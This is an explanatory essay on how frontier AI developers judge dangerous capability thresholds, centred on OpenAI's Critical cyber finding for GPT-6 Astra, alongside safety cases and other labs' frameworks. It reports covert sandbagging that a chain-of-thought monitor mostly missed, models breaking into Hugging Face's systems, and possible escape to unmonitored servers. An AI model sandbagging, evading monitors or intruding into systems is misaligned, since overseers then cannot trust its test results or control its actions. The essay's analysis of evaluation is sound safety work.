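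Testing each step of a task separately can show that a model's success rate is low in far fewer attempts than testing the whole task. Suppose an attack has five steps that a model must complete, and the model fails each step 44 times out of 44. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that the model's success rate is below 10% on every step. If the steps are independent, its success rate on the whole attack is below one in 100,000. Testing the whole attack would take almost 300,000 attempts, all of them failures, to reach the same bound.

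This calculation can easily be wrong. If the model gets ten tries at each step during the attack, a 10% success rate becomes 65%, and the limit on its chance of completing the whole attack rises from 0.001% to about 12%. The steps may also not be independent, because a model can learn from one step how to do the next. And if an attacker can skip a step or do it without the model, the model's failure at that step doesn't prevent the attack.

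Partial progress is also an unreliable measure of how far a model is from being able to complete a task. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, but it completed the whole range once.

Margins can disappear quickly as models improve. AISI's 14-hour estimate for the leading models on cyber tasks is about 50 times its 16-minute estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although part of that difference comes from a larger token budget.

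### Limiting the claim to one kind of attacker

To rule out misuse, an evaluator only has to find what the attackers could find, not everything a model could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, though they thought in 2024 that evaluations fell well short of it. Evaluators would need to be better than the attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model.

Evaluators can have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it. They lose most of these advantages if attackers can download or steal the model. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outperform amateurs but perhaps not intelligence agencies, whose abilities are secret. The approach also doesn't cover a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, because it might use abilities that no person has managed to elicit.

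The number of failures an evaluator needs to see depends on how many attempts an attacker can afford. Suppose a criminal has $1,000 and each attempt costs $10, so he can make 100 attempts. After 299 straight failures, the evaluator still can't rule out a success rate just under 1% with 95% confidence, and that rate would give him about a 63% chance of at least one success. To show with the same confidence that his chance is below 5%, she would need about 5,840 straight failures. That is about 58 times as many attempts as he can afford, and the ratio is the same whatever his budget.

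Ruling out success by a state-backed group therefore takes fewer failed tests if the group can risk only three attempts on a live network. About 175 failures on a faithful copy of that network would be enough, provided the evaluators could match the group's skill and tools.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step, with evidence, why its system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the method to 1965, when the British nuclear industry formally introduced it. Buhl and colleagues stress that a safety case assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. An inability argument is the simplest kind of safety argument for AI, since it claims that the model couldn't cause serious harm even without safeguards.

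*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model can't add to the risk of cyberattacks. The developer first identifies the easiest ways the model could add to that risk. For example, it might help someone with some technical knowledge but no hacking skill attack critical infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. If the model can't help with the easiest attacks, it probably can't help with harder ones.

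The developer then chooses capture-the-flag tasks that resemble the attack and measures how well non-experts and apprentices do on them. Finally, it tests the model, alone or with people using it, and argues that the results stay below the apprentice's level. Goemans and colleagues base the required elicitation effort on the attacker's sophistication, so ruling out a more sophisticated attacker requires more work on prompts, tools and fine-tuning.

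Goemans and colleagues also list ways the argument could fail, which safety engineers call defeaters. A developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks on which its model does badly. A foreign government might have a private collection of security flaws to train the model on, which would make the developer's own fine-tuning a poor guide to what the model could do. To allow for problems with elicitation and unknown improvements in tools, they suggest setting the capability limit low enough to leave room for error.

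Other gaps are harder to close. The template can't test for entirely new kinds of attack, so it relies on monitoring after release and a plan to take the model offline. It also assumes some claims without evidence, including the claim that it identifies every important way a test could understate a model's abilities.

Numerical safety targets create a further difficulty. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the chance of an event that kills at least a thousand people may not exceed one in ten million per year. Goemans and colleagues avoid such numbers because they don't think developers can yet reliably connect them to test results.

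Published evaluations often leave out most of this reasoning. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for usually not explaining why their results are a sign of safety, even though those results often look strong. To make a safety case, a developer would at least have to write that explanation down, and others could check it for weak steps.

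Inability arguments stop working when models acquire the capability. *Safety Cases* predicts that these arguments will fail before AI can automate half of all cognitive work, because systems that useful would probably have some dangerous capabilities too. In 2024, the paper could still cite escaping to an unmonitored server as something that evaluations strongly suggested AI systems couldn't do.

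That example looks dated after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw and moved from one system to another during the break-in. A developer of models like these can no longer base a cyber safety case on the claim that they are unable to carry out attacks.

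Developers can instead argue that their safeguards would prevent harm, which *Safety Cases* calls a control argument. That argument still depends on a negative claim, because developers have to show that neither users nor the model can get around the safeguards.

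## How demonstrations become decisions about capability thresholds

In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest level of cyber capability. The model had got through some strong defences but not others, so the decision depended on how much a few successes could prove. OpenAI published its conclusions in stages over 25 days.

### OpenAI's rule for cybersecurity

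OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, by which OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of such harm, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat.

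A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of all severity levels and write working exploits for them, without human intervention, "in many hardened real-world critical systems". A hardened system has extra protections that make its flaws difficult to exploit. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

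A model that reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI has to halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

The framework puts no number on "many". OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for more intensive work such as attacks supervised by experts. The group weighs all the evidence, including how sound each test was, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, overseen by a board committee, and no particular success or score automatically determines the outcome.

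In the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic called the High cyber threshold vague and thought the Critical threshold sounded "extremely high". OpenAI placed a model at that level less than 17 months after publishing the framework.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On August 7, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. This means only that OpenAI no longer had good enough evidence that the model fell short of that level, which is a much weaker claim than saying the model had reached it.

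OpenAI acted on the weaker claim anyway. It paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model wherever it could use tools. It also planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. Under the framework, work on safeguards starts once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, still called the evidence preliminary. By then, a significant number of projects involving Astra had been on hold for over a week. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models were using.

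Only some of these burdens came from the suspicion about Astra. The July break-in at Hugging Face had already led OpenAI to pause some training for two weeks and to hold back a large training run, which it restarted on August 28. The August 7 finding extended the monitoring requirement from training and testing to every use of Astra with tools.

On September 1, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra "meets" the Critical threshold. Astra was the first model it had placed there. OpenAI released Astra two days later, but at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work. The framework allows a company to release a Critical model if its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

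Deciding in two steps let OpenAI continue some work on Astra while it built safeguards. If it had concluded on August 7 that Astra was Critical, its own rule would have required it to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. The weaker finding could be a loophole, since a developer might stay at "cannot rule out" for months. It probably made little difference in Astra's case, because the interval was under four weeks and OpenAI had paused the work that fell short of its new controls.

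### The tests supervised by experts

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was poor evidence for the decision, because the model may have remembered some of the old flaws. The most direct evidence came from attacks the model carried out on current, widely used products while OpenAI's security experts supervised it.

Astra received a goal, the product's source code, working copies of the program, and common tools for examining software. It ran in Codex, OpenAI's standard scaffold for programming, with access to the web. It could also divide the work among up to 64 subagents, which are additional runs of a model. OpenAI allowed its experts only to supervise for safety and check the results.

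One target was a web browser. Browsers run the code in web pages inside a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer. An attacker usually has to take control of the code inside the sandbox and then break out of it. After 29 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws and built an attack that did both. If someone opened an HTML file in the browser, the attacker could run commands on that person's computer.

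That copy of the browser lacked some of the released product's protections, but Astra adapted its exploit to the official version in another 12 hours. The second success matters more for the threshold, because the condition concerns real systems with their protections in place.

The other target was an operating system's kernel, which controls everything else on the computer. Within 12 hours, Astra had written an exploit that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. OpenAI's announcement describes several flaws combined into one attack, while the system card describes an exploit that used one of the flaws Astra had found. The exploit is useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. An attacker might gain that ability with a browser exploit like Astra's.

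OpenAI withheld the names of both products because some users may still be running versions with the flaws. That is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well protected the products were. OpenAI also doesn't report how many runs it made or how many other targets its experts tried.

### Whether a few successes amount to "many"

Irregular tested Astra independently and found a large improvement with a clear limit. None of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware had planted flaws. Irregular reports these success rates, grouped by how hard it had predicted the challenges would be:

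| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra produced one of its most impressive results, an exploit for a common browser's JavaScript engine, with the browser's content sandbox switched off. An attacker would need a second exploit to escape the sandbox on an ordinary computer.

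The Elite result is weaker evidence of a limit than it looks, because there were only seven Elite challenges. A model with a 35% chance of solving each would still fail all seven about 5% of the time. The difficulty labels are also a poor guide to how often these models succeed. Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and Sol's success rate was nearly the same on all three levels below Elite.

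Irregular's finding about hardened targets seems to conflict with OpenAI's browser test, possibly because the two tests gave the model different help. OpenAI allowed web access and dozens of subagents, while Irregular ran its tests without public internet access. Irregular may also mean something stricter by "fully hardened" than OpenAI means by "hardened", the word in the threshold.

The best argument against OpenAI's decision starts from the ordinary meaning of "many", since OpenAI described only two successes on hardened products, and one of them works only if the attacker already has access to the machine. The harm described in the framework is someone using a model to attack military or industrial systems, and neither test involved one. Irregular's results show success on many real targets, but not on the most heavily protected ones. On this reading, the September 1 evidence showed that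 Astra could break into some hardened systems, which is less than the threshold requires.

The best argument for the decision is that the threshold describes what a model can do, so nobody has to break into many systems to show that it applies. The tests are a sample of possible targets. If OpenAI tried only the browser and the operating system, Astra succeeded on both, and the exact 95% interval for its success rate on similar targets runs from 16% to 100%. Even at 16%, Astra could break about 16 of every 100 such products, which most people would call many.

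This calculation treats the two products as a random sample, which they probably weren't. If OpenAI's experts had tried ten targets and described only the two successes, the bottom of the interval would fall to 2.5% of products. The number of targets tried matters here just as the number of attempts matters when estimating a success rate.

Other results support the claim of breadth. Irregular saw Astra exploit previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that let people without an account read and change data in a widely used database system. OpenAI also built Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges based on software similar to what it uses internally. All but one of the flaws in the challenges were previously unknown. Astra succeeded on 10 challenges and Sol on 1. The Sandbox Bench results are weaker evidence because OpenAI surrounds such software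 with further layers of protection.

Whether a demonstration meets the threshold also depends on what counts as a "system". Exploits for two products reach only two systems if each product counts as one, but if each computer counts, a single exploit for a popular browser could reach millions, including some in hospitals and power companies. Counting computers fits the harm that OpenAI wants to prevent, but counting products more naturally describes what a model must be able to do.

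The published evidence supports OpenAI's decision better as a prediction about Astra than as a description of what Astra had already done. OpenAI's own rule is to make a judgement based on all the evidence, so a prediction is enough. A developer with a stricter rule, such as one requiring successful attacks on ten named products, would have had to keep testing.

Later evidence favours OpenAI's conclusion under the other condition, which doesn't contain the word "many". Astra reliably broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose security design had been reviewed, according to AISI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes this exercise as a test of whether AI can mount novel attacks on a hardened corporate network. That is close to the condition's wording, though no security team was defending the network. These results came three months after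 the September 1 decision, so they can't justify it, but they make it more likely that the decision was correct.

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

In biology, by contrast, OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution, without claiming to have shown that the model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Astra had exceeded the indicative threshold on three of the four tests of laboratory knowledge once OpenAI adjusted for refusals. OpenAI noted that studies of people doing real laboratory work might eventually change its conclusion.

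A model would reach Critical in biology if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or engineer a biological weapon without human intervention. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical because the model fell short on all four relevant tests. In one test, the model had to predict how well altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble. Astra scored 0.528, almost the same as Sol and below the threshold of 0.600.

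That conclusion has a weaker basis than the cyber decision. A working browser exploit is an instance of the capability OpenAI was worried about, while a low score on a prediction task is indirect evidence that a model couldn't design a weapon. OpenAI calls the thresholds for these tests preliminary, and for three of them it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

Astra can underperform on request and hide that it is doing so. When OpenAI told it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge while avoiding detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. The experiment doesn't show that Astra did this on the biology tests, but it makes conclusions from low scores less secure.

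Anthropic's earlier policy also used capability thresholds, and required stronger protections if the company couldn't rule out that a model had crossed one. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with such protections, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, although it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold. This resembles OpenAI's position on August 7, except that Anthropic released the model at that point.

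Anthropic's policy has placed more weight on overall risk since the February 2026 version. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the company tested the model's "overall level of risk in several areas". Anthropic judged the alignment risk to be very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Alignment risk is the danger that the model would act against its developer's intentions.

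Anthropic also judges some models by comparison. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new worrying traits. This avoids repeating a long assessment for every release. But any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over, and a model that is no better overall may still be better at one dangerous task.

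The strongest reason to assess risk instead of capability is that two products can share a model but carry different risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. A successful attack by Mythos would be good evidence of what the shared model can do, but it would show little about what a member of the public could do with Fable.

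Assessing overall risk makes it harder to predict what a demonstration will lead to than setting capability thresholds does. A developer that sets thresholds has at least said in advance which capabilities will trigger which safeguards. When capability is one consideration among several, a striking success may change nothing, and outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the developer has broken its own rule.

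Google DeepMind tries to act before a model becomes dangerously capable. In 2024, it introduced Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to play a role in severe harm (Google DeepMind, 2024). It planned frequent "early warning evaluations" to alert the company when a model was getting close to one of these levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, reports that the company has added Tracked Capability Levels. These trigger assessment and protective measures when a risk becomes significant, but before the model reaches a critical level.

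Counting a task as solved after a single success makes sense for an early warning. Suppose an evaluator gives a model ten attempts at each of ten tasks and raises the alarm if it solves at least five. A model with a 10% success rate on every task will solve an average of 6.5 tasks at least once, so it will usually set off the alarm. If the evaluator required success in half of the attempts, the same model would almost never get credit for any task. The more sensitive rule gives the developer time to prepare, but further tests would have to show whether the model was reliable enough to count as reaching the critical level.

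### What a false alarm and a missed danger cost

A developer judging whether a model has crossed a threshold can raise a false alarm by applying safeguards the model didn't need, or miss a danger by leaving a dangerous model without them. Because a missed danger can do far more harm than a false alarm, a developer may be right to act on evidence even if the model still probably lacks the capability.

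Let *q* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *C* the cost of the safeguards, and *L* the expected harm that they would prevent if it has. The safeguards are worth their cost when:

q × L > C, or q > C/L

Suppose a Critical model without stronger safeguards would have a 5% chance of causing a $200 billion attack, and the safeguards would prevent it, so *L* is $10 billion. If the safeguards cost $500 million in computing power and delays, the developer should apply them once it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the model is Critical.

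A single success can be enough to pass that point. Suppose the developer starts with a 2% probability that the model is Critical and runs a test that a Critical model would pass 60% of the time and a weaker model 10% of the time. If the model passes, the probability rises to about 11%. The safeguards are now clearly worthwhile, even though there is an 89% chance that the model isn't Critical.

OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of dangerous models that set off an alarm. The hypothetical test has only 11% precision and 60% recall. A developer could raise the precision by requiring three successes in a row for an alarm, but the test would then miss more dangerous models.

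The same calculation supports responding in stages. Basic monitoring that cost $5 million and prevented a tenth of the harm would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%. That monitoring would be worth keeping even if the model failed the test, since the probability would still be about 0.9%. Cancelling the model at a cost of $6 billion would make sense only above 60%. OpenAI followed roughly this pattern with Astra, expanding its monitoring and pausing some work on a suspicion, then restricting access once it had firmer evidence.

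It also explains how OpenAI could reasonably act on August 7 even though it could not yet say that Astra was Critical. An 11% chance that a model meets the threshold can justify expensive safeguards, but a developer that announced on those odds that its model met the threshold would usually be wrong.

The numbers are much less certain in practice. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes the company's estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios as highly uncertain because there is so little historical data, but the company still uses them to decide which dangers to work on first. If *L* could be ten times larger or smaller, the probability at which a developer should act could be as low as 0.5% or as high as 50%.

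*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives a reason to think that *L* is fairly small for some models. When people can use a model only through its developer, the developer will probably notice small-scale misuse before anything larger happens, and can then withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable for attacks that need the model's continued help, but weaker for exploits, because an attacker who has saved one can keep using it after the developer cuts off access.

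Withdrawing a model also doesn't protect against harm it causes before release, as happened in the break-in at Hugging Face. After later testing, OpenAI believed that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the break-in. But leaving them on would also have spoiled the test, so running it in a more secure environment was the better precaution. The monitoring OpenAI has since added is expensive, but the expense is small compared with the severe harm in its framework.

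False alarms also harm people. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity work and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If defenders lose access to a model that could have found a flaw in their software, an attacker using another model may find it first. *C* should include this harm, which is easy to leave out because it doesn't fall on the developer.

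### Whether the threshold depends on the evaluator's effort

Another objection is that acting on any success punishes the developers who test most carefully. OpenAI gave Astra source code, dozens of subagents and 41 hours in total to break into the browser. A rival that tested the same model with one agent for two hours might have found nothing and placed it at High. The two companies would then assign the same model different levels, and a developer that wanted to avoid expensive safeguards would have a reason to stop testing early.

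The simplest answer to the objection, though a partial one, is that the threshold concerns what the model can do, and more effort only helps the evaluator find out. It is partial because OpenAI's definition refers to a model with tools, and what a model can do depends on which tools it has and how long it can work. The threshold therefore means little unless someone specifies how much help to allow.

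OpenAI aims to draw out as much capability as the attacker in its threat model could, using the most powerful settings, the best available scaffolds, and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If it plans to let people download a model, it should also consider what they could achieve by training it further. Under this rule, a two-hour test with one agent would be inadequate for judging whether a well-funded criminal group could use the model to break into a browser, so it wouldn't lower the model's level.

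Tests can also use more resources than an attacker would have. If only a few governments could afford the computing power behind a success, it doesn't show what ordinary criminals could do. OpenAI hasn't published the cost of the browser test, so readers can't tell how many attackers could afford to repeat it. In one respect the test was stricter than a real attack, because OpenAI didn't let its experts give Astra any ideas, and a skilled attacker would have no reason to withhold them.

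The objection is stronger against findings that a model has not reached a threshold. Too little effort by the testers can easily explain a model's failure, but not a genuine browser exploit. OpenAI accepts that any single round of testing gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, and promises to reassess its tests as scaffolds and methods improve. But the company still decides how hard to look for a result that would cost it money.

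Outside testers with enough time and access reduce this problem, as does a clear account of which tests informed the decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that informed its assessment of Critical cyber capability from those included only for information. A developer that reports a model below a threshold could also report the resources it used to look for evidence that the model reaches it.
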